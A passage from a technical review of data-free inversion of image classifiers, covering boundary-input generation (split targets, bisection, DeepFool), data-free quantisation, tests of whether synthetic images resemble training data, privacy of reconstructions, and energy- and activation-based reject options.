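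| Network Inversion generator, from Suhail and Sethi | Weights | One training run, then one pass per image | High between feature vectors | Mode collapse, or variety unlike that of the real class |
| Robust-classifier synthesis, from Santurkar and colleagues | Weights of an adversarially trained network; real images for the published starting points | One optimisation per image, after costly training by the developer | Depends on the starting points | High Inception Scores that overstate resemblance to real data |
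| Transformer inversion, from Heo and Choi | Weights | About an hour for 128 complete images; up to ten times faster with partial ones | Not measured directly | No stored statistics to match; fast versions give partial images |
| Diffusion guidance, from Gao and colleagues | Weights and an outside diffusion model; real features for one of the two signals | Many denoising steps per image | Potentially high | Realism that comes from the diffusion model's own training data |

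## Generating inputs near a decision boundary

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary between classes $s$ and $t$ as the set of inputs that get equal scores for both:

$$B_{s,t} = \{x : z_s(x) = z_t(x)\}.$$

A third class may still score higher than both $s$ and $t$, so a boundary input must also have $s$ and $t$ as its two highest-scoring classes.

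A classifier's weights define the decision boundary between classes exactly, but they don't define the edge of the region that the training images occupied, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and chooses class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. All its training points lay within 10 of the origin. The point (400.6, −299.2) scores exactly 0, so it is on the decision boundary, but about 490 away from the nearest possible training point. The point (300, 400) is just as far out and scores 2,495, while no training point could have scored more than 45. An input far from the training data can therefore get a more confident classification than any training input.

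*BOOD* (2025) takes features near the boundaries between known classes and uses a diffusion model to turn them into images, which then serve as out-of-distribution (OOD) examples for training a detector. This may help with unfamiliar images that fall between known classes, but it gives no direct examples of unfamiliar inputs far from any boundary. The method also needs real training images.

### Optimising towards a split target

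The loop that produces class-representative inputs can also make boundary inputs if the target is split between two classes:

1. Choose classes $s$ and $t$. Set their target probabilities to 0.5 and all others to 0.
2. Start from noise, or from a class-representative input of either class.
3. Run the usual loop with the loss $\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac12\log p_s - \tfrac12\log p_t$, plus any smoothness or batch-normalisation penalties.
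4. Stop when $z_s$ and $z_t$ are almost equal and both are above every other logit.

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is split evenly between the first two classes, the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.165, −0.255, 0.090). A gradient descent step on the logits lowers the first and third and raises the second.

The loss is a poor stopping rule because a 60% to 40% split already brings it down to 0.714, close to its minimum of $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The fixed-length steps that Dean and Sarkar use also tend to jump from one side of the boundary to the other. Reducing the step size $\alpha$ as the two logits approach each other avoids this.

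A generator can also use split targets. Suhail and Sethi's random conditioning vectors almost never contain exact ties, but a tester could supply vectors with two equal entries and drop the cross-entropy term, because it favours a single class.

### Bisecting the line between two inputs

Bisection needs no gradients. It starts with two images that the classifier assigns to different classes, such as a class-representative input for each:

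1. Call the images $x_s$ and $x_t$, after their classes.
2. Classify the midpoint, $x_m = (x_s + x_t)/2$.
3. If the answer is $s$, replace $x_s$ with $x_m$. If it is $t$, replace $x_t$. If it is any other class, report failure.
4. Stop if the probabilities of $s$ and $t$ at $x_m$ differ by less than a small threshold. Otherwise return to step 2.

Karimi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.0001. Each round halves the distance between the two images, so 20 rounds reduce it to about a millionth of its starting value. An implementation should also limit the number of rounds, because rounding errors can stop a very steep classifier from meeting the threshold.

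The failure in step 3 is common. When Karimi and colleagues bisected between random pairs of real automobile and bird images from CIFAR-10, they reached the boundary for only 12% of pairs with ResNet and 14% with GoogLeNet. The failure occurs, for example, if the logit of $s$ falls steadily from 10 to 0 along the line while the logit of $t$ rises steadily from 0 to 10 and the logit of a third class stays at 6. At the midpoint, $s$ and $t$ are tied at 5, so the classifier predicts the third class.

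Their own method, DeepDIG, first brings the endpoints closer together. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, alters each real image just enough to change the classifier's prediction from $s$ to $t$. A second autoencoder alters the result until the prediction changes back to $s$. The method then bisects between the two altered images, which are on opposite sides of the boundary and close to it. This raised the success rates to 71% and 74%. Both autoencoders learn from real training images, so a tester with only the weights can't use DeepDIG as published.

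Karimi and colleagues used the resulting images to study the boundaries of six networks, two each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They moved in small steps between pairs of boundary inputs and counted how often the predicted class changed. For MNIST, it changed about twice as often per step in a convolutional network as in a fully connected one, which suggests that the convolutional network has a more complicated boundary. The boundary inputs for digits and clothing looked much like real images, but in two-dimensional plots of the feature vectors they occupied a different region from the training and test images. A realistic appearance is therefore weak evidence that the classifier represents a boundary input the way it represents real data.

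### Crossing the nearest boundary with DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. For a linear score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, a formula gives it directly. The distance to the boundary is $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert$, and the nearest boundary point is

$$x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The earlier classifier has $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, so the input $x = (3, 4)$ has a score of $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$. The length of $w$ is 5, so the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $20/5 = 4$. Adding $-\tfrac{20}{25}(3, 4) = (-2.4, -3.2)$ to $x$ gives the boundary point $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has a score of $1.8 + 3.2 - 5 = 0$.

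A deep network's score doesn't change at a constant rate, so the formula is only accurate near the current point. For example, the one-dimensional score $f(x) = x^2 - 1$ has a boundary at $x = 1$. At $x = 3$, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the first linear step has length 1.33 and ends at 1.67, two thirds of the way to the boundary. Repeating the step with the score and slope at each new point gives 1.13, 1.008 and 1.00003.

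With many inputs, the boundary itself can also bend. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured its curvature around real CIFAR-10 test images and found that it bent towards the image in some directions and away in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, so linear steps should be more accurate on networks trained this way.

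For a network with several classes, DeepFool works as follows:

1. Record the current class $c$.
2. For every other class $k$, compute the gap $g_k = z_c - z_k$ and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Estimate the distance to each boundary as $g_k/\lVert\nabla g_k\rVert$ and choose the class with the smallest.
4. Move the image by $-g_k\nabla g_k/\lVert\nabla g_k\rVert^2$ for that class.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answer changes.

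The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second most likely class. If one class has a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 1, the estimated distance to its boundary is 2. For another class with a larger gap of 3 and a gradient of length 6, the estimated distance is 0.5.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 so that the image crosses the boundary. In the linear example this gives (0.552, 0.736), with a score of −0.4. A tester who wants a point on the boundary can bisect between the images just before and after the crossing. The method is greedy and may not find the nearest boundary point. But on one CIFAR-10 network, its average change was 2.3% of the image's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), slightly less than the 2.4% from a much slower optimisation method.

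Logits work better than probabilities here. In the linear example, if $f$ is the difference between the two logits, the probability of class A at (3, 4) is almost exactly 1 and hardly changes with $x$. A linear step based on the difference between the probabilities would be about 49 million units long, although the boundary is only 4 units away. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports a related problem with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel according to the sign of the loss gradient. The method worked much less well from points that were not reasonably close to the training data, because the gradients there were vanishingly small. Class-representative inputs may have the same problem, since the optimiser has pushed them to very high confidence.

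DeepFool needs only the classifier's weights and a starting image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used real images, but Dean and Sarkar ran it on class-representative inputs to compute a robustness score.

For most purposes, a split target is the best of the three procedures to start with, because it lets the tester choose the pair of classes and can include the same penalties as ordinary inversion. Bisection is useful for refining an image that is already close to the boundary, and DeepFool is preferable when the distance to the boundary matters.

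### Boundary inputs in data-free quantisation

Quantisation makes a network smaller and faster by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The rounding shifts the decision boundaries slightly, which mostly affects images close to them. In one experiment in *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), quantisation changed 5.3% of the decisions on held-out images but 24.5% of those near a boundary. Developers usually correct this by retraining the quantised network on real data. Data-free methods instead retrain it on synthetic images to match the original network's outputs.

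Choi, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Qimera*, suspected that the synthetic images lacked examples near the boundaries. They tested this on a 4-bit CIFAR-100 network by adding 1,500 real images to the synthetic ones:

| Images used for retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 63.39% |
| Synthetic plus 1,500 real images that did not confuse the original network | 63.91% |
| Synthetic plus 1,500 real images that confused it | 65.75% |
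| All the original data | 68.28% |

The confusing images helped much more than the same number of ordinary ones. But Choi and colleagues defined confusing images as those with a top probability below 25%, which means the probability is spread over at least five classes. The experiment therefore supports using ambiguous images in general more than it supports using images on the boundary between two classes.

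Qimera makes ambiguous images without data. Its generator, based on the one in *Generative Low-bitwidth Data Free Quantization* (2020), receives random noise plus an embedding, a learned list of numbers for each class. Qimera mixes the embeddings and the labels in the same proportions:

$$\hat{x} = G\big(\epsilon + \lambda e_s + (1-\lambda)e_t\big), \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_s + (1-\lambda) y_t,$$

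where $G$ is the generator, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $e_s$ and $e_t$ are the embeddings, and $y_s$ and $y_t$ are one-hot labels. The embeddings start as the weight vectors of the classifier's last layer. The proportions are random, and for two classes only about 23% of draws fall between 40% and 60%. Many of the mixed images therefore have targets well to one side of the boundary.

On CIFAR-100 at 4 bits, Qimera reached 65.10% accuracy without any real images. With a 4-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet it reached 66.25%, compared with 53.02% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 77.73% before quantisation. On 4-bit CIFAR-10, however, it got 91.26%, while an earlier method got 92.13%. The ImageNet result is also weak evidence about boundaries between pairs of classes, because the best setting mixed 500 embeddings per image and the smallest mixture tested was 100. When 500 classes are mixed,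 the largest share of a label is typically only 2% or 3%. Some of the gain may come from more varied images and softer labels.

Choi and colleagues also tried blending the pixels of two synthetic images, which lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy at 4 bits from 63.39% to 62.99%. To see why, they summed the classifier's outputs for classes outside the chosen pair. On CIFAR-10 the total was 0.8 for blended pixels and 0.00013 for Qimera's images. The points that bisection tests are also pixel blends, so a tester who bisects between class-representative inputs should expect the classifier to often predict a third class at points between them.

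Later methods have outperformed Qimera, mostly by seeking difficult images in general. The survey *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes one, HAST, that makes images harder for the quantised network to fit. *Adaptive Data-Free Quantization* (2023) generates images between two "boundaries", but these are limits on agreement between the original and quantised networks, not decision boundaries.

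*SynQ* (Kim, Kim and Kang, 2026) combines difficult images with a filter that removes fine-grained noise. When the original network gives an image's intended class a probability below about 50%, SynQ drops the intended label and uses only the network's output probabilities. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, SynQ reached 67.90% accuracy at 4 bits, compared with 63.84% for Qimera. At 3 bits, SynQ reached 52.02% and Qimera 1.17%, so generating images near the boundaries did not keep Qimera accurate under severe rounding.

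*Beyond Similarity Entropy* (2026) describes the mainstream way of generating images for vision transformers as minimising a target loss plus a prior loss. The target could be split between classes to generate inputs near their decision boundary. *Calibrate in Context* (2026) found that, with nearly the same compute, optimising 256 images for longer worked better than optimising 512 for less time. A tester with limited compute might likewise make fewer boundary inputs and optimise each one for longer.

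A quantised network only has to copy the original, so the synthetic images used to train it can be useful without looking like anything. Choi and colleagues say that people can't interpret the images they generated. Success at quantisation is therefore good evidence that synthetic inputs can carry information about the boundaries between classes, but not that they resemble the images a classifier will process in use.

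The methods differ in whether they need real images:

| Method | Real images needed | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Split target, with the loop from Dean and Sarkar | None | Inputs between a chosen pair of classes |
| DeepDIG, from Karimi and colleagues | Training images, for the autoencoders and as starting points | Inputs between a chosen pair of classes |
| DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Real starting images in the published tests; synthetic ones also work | Inputs just across a nearby boundary |
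| Boundary measurements by Paiton and colleagues | 100 test images as starting points | Boundary points in many directions around each image |
| *BOOD* | Training images | Images from features near class boundaries, for use as OOD examples |
| Qimera, from Choi and colleagues | None | Inputs that mix two or more classes |
| SynQ, from Kim and colleagues | None | Difficult inputs, not necessarily on a boundary |

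### Failures and how to spot them

The optimiser may reach the boundary by adding adversarial noise, a faint pattern that changes the classifier's prediction but means nothing to a person. Paiton and colleagues searched for boundary points around real CIFAR-10 images in many mutually perpendicular directions. The changes were still hard to see after 50 directions with an ordinary network, but became noticeable at about the 20th with an adversarially trained one. The problem may be worse for synthetic starting images, since Suhail and Sethi note that classifiers are usually less robust to small changes around randomly generated images than around training examples.

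The signs of this failure are that the boundary input looks the same as its starting image and differs from it only in fine grain. A second classifier, if available, will often still give the input its original class with high confidence. The frequency spectrum can also help detect the failure. Kim and colleagues found that real images have most of their energy in low frequencies, while synthetic ones spread it more evenly. Filtering out the high frequencies raised the accuracy of a 3-bit network from 43.63% to 49.43%, the largest gain from any single part of their method. But filtering can push an image off the boundary, so the tester has to compare the two logits again afterwards.

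Missing class pairs are easy to overlook because the total number of images can still be large. Ten classes form 45 pairs, 100 classes form 4,950, and 1,000 classes form 499,500. A table of the number of boundary inputs for each pair will show the gaps. DeepFool is likely to leave many because the user can't choose the class it moves towards, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out. Using only the chosen class in step 3 lets the user set the target, though the input may still enter a third class on the way. With bisection, a gap may only mean that every line tried passed through another class. The tester should try new starting images, and then a split target, before concluding that two classes don't meet.

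Boundary points can also be far from any plausible image. Even around real images, Paiton and colleagues had to discard many points because their pixel values fell outside the valid range. In some of their tests on the ordinary network, only about 40% of the sampled directions gave a usable point. Clipping the values afterwards changes the logits, so it is better to clip during optimisation and recheck the final image. An image with valid pixel values can still be implausible. When Karimi and colleagues bisected between random photographs of clothing, some results showed trousers and a pullover on top of each other. This fault is easy to see in a picture of clothes, but finding its equivalent in a synthetic mammogram would probably require a radiologist.

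## Checking whether generated inputs resemble the training data

Training fits a classifier to $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of class $y$ given an image $x$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, describe the softmax output as an estimate of this quantity. It leaves out $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself. Bayes' rule shows why a tester needs both:

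$$p(x\mid y) = \frac{P(y\mid x)\,p(x)}{P(y)}.$$

Class-representative inputs ought to follow $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of images within one class. The classifier supplies only $P(y\mid x)$, which a tester could combine with many different choices of $p(x)$, the overall distribution of images. Each choice would describe a different collection of training images that fits the classifier equally well.

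Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement $x$, computes the logit $z = 3x$, and gives class A the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the two-class form of softmax. In one possible dataset, the measurements for classes A and B follow normal distributions with means 1.5 and −1.5 and standard deviation 1. In another, the means are 6 and −6 and the standard deviation is 2. For equally common classes with means $\pm m$ and standard deviation $s$, the ideal logit is $2mx/s^2$, which is $3x$ for both datasets.

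An input of $x = 1$ has a logit of 3, so class A gets a probability of 95%. At $x = 10$, the logit is 30 and the probability is almost exactly 100%. In the first dataset, $x = 10$ is 8.5 standard deviations from the mean of class A and would practically never occur. In the second, it is only 2 standard deviations away, which is fairly ordinary. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the tester can't tell from its output which dataset the developer used.

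This argument concerns the network's outputs, but its weights can hold a little more information about the training data. Batch-normalisation statistics record some averages over the training images, and a network may also memorise individual images. This information narrows the set of possible training datasets but does not identify which one was used.

### Confidence far from the training data

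The logistic example uses a straight-line score, but deep networks behave similarly at a large enough distance. Many contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein and colleagues proved that such networks give arbitrarily high confidence to some inputs far from the training data. The proof has three steps:

1. The inputs that switch the same units on and off form a region. Within it, the logits are $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ are constant. There are finitely many regions, and all of them are convex.
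2. Multiply an input $x$ by an increasing factor $\alpha$. The input moves along a straight line, which can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually stay in one of them.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls further ahead of the others as $\alpha$ grows, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

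The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and with max or average pooling. It doesn't cover vision transformers, because attention isn't linear within regions. It also requires that no region's $V$ has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result then holds for almost every starting input, except those that lead to a tie in step 3. Dividing the logits by a constant temperature, as ODIN does, doesn't help because the gap between them still grows without limit.

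The theorem's most important condition for images is that input values can grow without limit, whereas pixel values stay between 0 and 1. To test the idea on valid images, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence, then clipped the results to the valid range. The factor was typically 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, clipping turns about 88% of the pixel values into 1, so these images are mostly blank.

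A second test started from blurred noise and changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 to maximise the classifier's confidence, which is model inversion with a limit on how much the image can change. For CIFAR-10, this raised the average top probability from 82.5% to 100%, compared with 94.9% for real test images. The altered noise almost always got higher confidence than the photographs, so the AUROC of the confidence score was 3.5%, far below chance. A very high class probability is therefore no evidence that a generated image resembles the training data.

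Not every classifier behaves this way. A radial basis function network computes its logits from the distances between an input and the training points:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the training points $x_l$, every term is close to zero, so the logits are almost equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$. Hein and colleagues consider finding a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks an important open problem. They also retrained their classifiers to give low confidence around noise images, which cut the share of overconfident clipped images from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for SVHN. A tester without the training data can't retrain the network this way and has to use the original.

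### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

A low value of the basic inversion loss is not evidence that a generated image resembles the training data, because images that people cannot recognise can satisfy this loss almost perfectly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced unrecognisable images that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence, including white noise that a network labelled as a lion. They used networks trained on ImageNet or MNIST and searched for the images with gradient ascent or with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter a set of images and keep those that score best.

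The same problem appears with trained generators. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) adapted their generator to make images that a classifier labels with near-perfect confidence but that look unlike its training data. They showed examples for all ten classes of MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They did this mainly by replacing the soft conditioning vector with a one-hot vector. A one-hot vector has zero entropy, so the KL divergence and cross-entropy terms of the loss both become $-\log q_k$, and nothing keeps the classifier's confidence below 100%. They judged the difference from the training data by eye and reported neither a measured distance nor the share of generated images that reached such high confidence.

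Model metamers provide a stronger test. These are synthetic images whose activations at a chosen stage of a network match those of a real image. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted white noise until the activations matched. Each stage of these networks depends only on earlier ones, so all later stages matched too, including the predicted class.

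Feather and colleagues then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. Twenty-two people took part in one experiment, on five ImageNet networks, and 21 in another, on five networks trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early stages usually looked like the original image, but recognition fell at later stages and ended near chance (about 6% for 16 categories). Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. Changes to training or architecture made some metamers easier to recognise, but in every network tested the late-stage ones remained much harder to recognise than natural images.

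A tester without data can't make metamers, because each one needs a real image to match. But metamers meet a much stricter requirement than class-representative inputs, which only have to produce the right class. A late-stage metamer reproduces almost the whole pattern of activations that a particular photograph causes. If people can't recognise even these images, a match in the last layers is weak evidence that a generated image looks like the training data.

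### Activations above the real range

The features of class-representative inputs often don't match those of real images. In CIFAR-100 features, Dean and Sarkar found that the most active neurons were far above the range of real images. They compared two networks, one trained on a small part of the data and the other on all of it. Both classified their own training images perfectly, but the second had 17% higher test accuracy. The overshoot was worse in the second network, where it extended to more neurons. They also observed this behaviour in classes other than the one they plotted.

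They interpret the images more favourably, arguing that if a class-representative input captures every important feature of its class, each of those features must have appeared in at least one training image. Even if so, the features need not have appeared together. Suppose some dogs in the training data have floppy ears, others have pointed ears, and a few stand in snow. An image that strongly activates the neurons for all three features could score highly as a dog without resembling any dog in the dataset. The metamers suggest that the optimiser could also find a pattern that activates the floppy-ear neuron without looking like an ear.

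Because of the overshoot, the range of "normal" activations for a reject option may be too high if it is measured on synthetic images. Matching the batch-normalisation statistics reduces the problem, but a tester can't check by how much without real features.

### What distillation shows

The best evidence for resemblance comes from distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a trained teacher. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a student trained on the best synthetic images was almost as accurate on real photographs as its teacher. The synthetic images must therefore resemble photographs at least in activating many of the features that the teacher uses to classify real images.

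But a student can also learn from images from outside the training distribution. It learns to match the teacher's whole output, so an image of an unknown object can still be informative. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, training on photographs from a different collection produced a better student than training on images optimised to represent the ImageNet classes.

Distillation separates useful synthetic images from useless ones, since a student learned almost nothing from images made with cross-entropy alone. An accurate student therefore suggests that the images exercise a wide range of the teacher's features. It doesn't establish that the images look real, or that common and rare kinds of image appear in the right proportions. Measuring the student's accuracy also requires real labelled images. Without them, a tester can measure only how closely the student copies the teacher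 on other synthetic images, where the two may agree for the wrong reasons.

### The domain gap in continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns new classes in stages and tends to forget the old ones. Replaying old training images prevents much of this forgetting, but the developer may no longer have them. In *Always Be Dreaming*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic images could be replayed instead. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and, before each new task, trained a generator to invert the current network. The generator's loss favoured images that the network classified confidently, that were balanced across classes, that matched the network's batch-normalisation statistics, and that were smooth.

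| Training method | What it replays from old classes | Accuracy on all 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on new classes only | Nothing | 8.8% |
| DeepInversion's distillation losses | Synthetic images | 10.9% |
| Smith and colleagues' losses | Synthetic images made the same way | 33.7% |
| Simple rehearsal | 2,000 real images | 24.0% |
| BiC, which corrects the bias towards new classes | 2,000 real images | 45.9% |
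| Training on all classes together | Not applicable | 69.9% |

Synthetic images made with DeepInversion's losses barely helped. Smith and colleagues attributed this to the training set, in which all the old-class images were synthetic and all the new-class images were real. The network could separate old classes from new ones by telling synthetic images from real ones, so it later tended to assign real images of old classes to new classes.

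They measured this with a score called Mean Image Distance. For real images with mean feature vector $\mu_a$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$, and other images with mean $\mu_b$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MID} = \left\lVert \frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sigma_a} \right\rVert_2,$$

where the division is done feature by feature. For example, if two features have real means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and the synthetic means are 5 and 3, the differences are 3 and 4 standard deviations and the score is 5. After training on the second task with DeepInversion's losses, real images of the first ten classes were further from synthetic images of the same classes than from real images of ten different classes. A second distance measure, maximum mean discrepancy, gave the same ordering.

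Smith and colleagues' method removes the reward for using the shortcut. It trains the network's features to distinguish the new classes only from one another, while a separate loss keeps the features important to old classes from changing. Only the last layer learns to separate old classes from new. Restoring the ordinary classification loss reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 16.5%. This suggests that the synthetic images did contain useful information about the old classes, but that signs that they were synthetic were easier to learn.

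The distances were measured in a network already trained on both kinds of image, so they partly reflect how strongly it had learned to separate them. The gap could be smaller in the original classifier. The experiment still shows that a network readily learns the difference if its training rewards doing so, which is also a risk for a detector fitted to synthetic images. Results were less encouraging with larger images. In a single run on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, Smith and colleagues' method reached 71.5%, while an older method that replayed no images reached 72.7%.

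### Reconstruction and privacy

Some inversion methods are meant to recover the training images themselves. Suhail and colleagues added terms to their generator's loss that favour images on which the classifier behaves as it does on training data. The classifier should label these images confidently and keep the same label when they change slightly. The gradient of its loss with respect to its weights should also be small, since training has already reduced the loss on the real images. Further terms favour smooth images with valid pixel values.

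The reconstructions looked much more like training images than the ordinary inversions did, but their quality fell as the training set grew. The experiments used MNIST and FashionMNIST classifiers trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. A network with many weights can memorise individual examples from a small training set, but with a larger one it has to rely more on features that many images share. Results from small training sets may therefore overstate what a tester could recover from a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of images.

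Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers*, compared three kinds of network using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which reaches 1 for identical images. They scored each reconstruction against the closest training image:

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Convolutional | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
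| Vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The fully connected networks scored highest on every dataset, probably because they have separate weights for each pixel, while convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the image. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the paper gives no baseline. Choosing the closest of many training images raises the score, and even a new handwritten 3 will resemble some training 3. If unseen test digits also scored about 0.83, the MNIST reconstructions would be good digits but not evidence of memorisation.

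Generated images that closely resemble the training data can compromise privacy. A synthetic mammogram that reproduces a patient's scan would be excellent test material, but it would also disclose data that the developer had withheld. Before releasing the weights, developers can check for this by generating images with a reconstruction loss and measuring the distance from each one to its nearest training image and its nearest held-out image. The training and held-out sets should be the same size and come from the same source. If the training images are consistently closer, the network has probably memorised some of them. A hospital that receives a medical classifier without its training data can't run this comparison, so it should treat realistic images generated from the classifier as potentially sensitive.

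### A checking procedure

Without the training images, a tester can't measure resemblance directly, but four checks can expose images that clearly lack it. The first is to generate images from several random starts for each class (Dean and Sarkar used five) and compare their feature vectors by cosine similarity, within and between classes. If images of the same class are no more alike than images of different classes, the results probably depend too much on the starting noise. Consistent features suggest that the optimiser has found something stable in the classifier, but the training images may not share it, since the overshoot appeared from all five starts. Very similar features can also mean that the images vary too little. The check doesn't suit Network Inversion generators, because their loss pushes the features of images in the same class apart.

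The next check is to give the images to independently trained classifiers for the same classes and count how often they choose the intended label, then do the same with a control set made without batch-normalisation matching. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet test, other networks recognised the intended class far more often in DeepInversion images than in images made with only smoothness and pixel-size penalties. Feather and colleagues found that recognition of metamers by other networks was a good predictor of recognition by people, so this check may partly replace human inspection when there are too many images to look at.

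However, classifiers can share weaknesses. According to *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), images evolved to fool one network also fooled another that had the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. The second classifier should therefore have a different architecture and, if possible, different training data. For mammograms, Stadnick and colleagues packaged five classifiers that could be used, though three of them share a source of training images. Even if all the classifiers agree, that doesn't show how often such images occurred in the training data.

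The third check is to run a batch of generated inputs, with roughly the training mix of classes, through the network and compare the mean and variance of each channel with the stored values. A good match is unsurprising if the inversion loss already includes these statistics. A tester can make the check more informative by leaving a few layers out of the loss and examining the match there. Early layers are especially worth checking because metamers generally differ from the original image at stages before the matched one.

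A few real images allow a more direct comparison of feature ranges, though images from deployment may differ from the training data. Mean Image Distance can summarise the result, but it compares only means, so a thousand copies of one image would score zero if that image's features equalled the real average. Even a match in every late-layer feature can't establish that the images look real, because metamers match the features of a real image while remaining unrecognisable.

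A final check is to have people identify the images without knowing the intended classes. Feather and colleagues' design is a good one to follow because viewers choose from a fixed list of categories, so the tester can compare the results with chance. Mixing in noise images as a control would help reveal guessing. For mammograms, the viewers should be radiologists, who should also note whether details such as tissue and lesions are anatomically plausible. People may miss faint patterns that strongly affect the classifier, and they can't judge from appearance whether an image is typical of a dataset they haven't seen. A smoothness prior or diffusion model can also make an image look convincing without providing any more information about the training data.

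An image can be useful even if people don't recognise its intended class. Santurkar and colleagues found that a classifier trained to separate horses from zebras could rely on backgrounds. When it did, optimising its score changed the scenery more than the animal. A viewer wouldn't accept the result as a picture of a zebra, but it would accurately reveal a weakness in the classifier. Such an image is worth keeping for a robustness test, though it would be a poor substitute for real zebra images when setting up a reject option.

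## Building a reject option for a classifier that cannot be retrained

A tester who has only the weights can build a reject option by scoring each new image from the network's activations, without changing the classifier. Some scores need only the network, while others also require a large set of synthetic class-representative inputs. Generating these inputs is worth the computing time only if they improve detection.

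### Softmax and energy scores

The softmax score is 1 minus the top softmax probability. Its weakness is that very different logits can all give top probabilities close to 100%. In a ResNet-50 that Begon and Geurts trained on CIFAR-10, the top logit for test images averaged 11.3. The ten class weight vectors and the constants each averaged almost exactly zero, so the logits of any image added up to roughly zero. If the other nine logits are equal, a top logit of 11.3 gives a probability of 99.997%, and a top logit of 5 still gives 96.6%.

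The energy score, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, uses the logits directly. An image with a top logit of 11.3 scores −11.3 and one with a top logit of 5 scores −5.0, so the second now looks clearly less familiar. When one logit is far above the rest, the energy is close to minus that logit. ODIN's large temperature works for a similar reason. With a temperature of 1,000 and $K$ classes, Begon and Geurts show that the top probability is approximately

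$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_{\text{top}} - \bar z}{1000K},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. It therefore ranks images by how far the top logit is above the average.

Neither score is reliable very far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that the top logit's lead over the others can keep growing there. If the top logit itself grows, the energy keeps falling and the input looks more and more familiar.

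### How C2IR works

C2IR, the data-free detector from Chen and colleagues, compares a new image with the average activations of its predicted class. The stored batch-normalisation averages are less suitable because they pool all the classes. For example, if a channel averages 0 for cats and 4 for trucks, and the stored average is 2, an unfamiliar image with an activation of 2 matches the stored average, while a typical cat or truck is 2 away from it. With class averages, a typical cat or truck matches its own class, and the unfamiliar image is 2 away from both classes.

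C2IR estimates the class averages from synthetic images:

1. For each class $c$, generate images with cross-entropy and batch-normalisation matching.
2. At each layer $l$, average every channel over all positions in the image. For channel $k$ of image $x$, this gives $a_{l,k}(x)$.
3. Average the gradient of class $c$'s output score with respect to each channel's activations, over positions and over the synthetic images of the class. Apply softmax across the channels to get weights $\beta^c_{l,k}$ that add up to one.
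4. Combine the channels of each layer into one number, $m^c_l(x) = \sum_k \beta^c_{l,k}\, a_{l,k}(x)$, and store its average over the synthetic images, $\bar m^c_l$.
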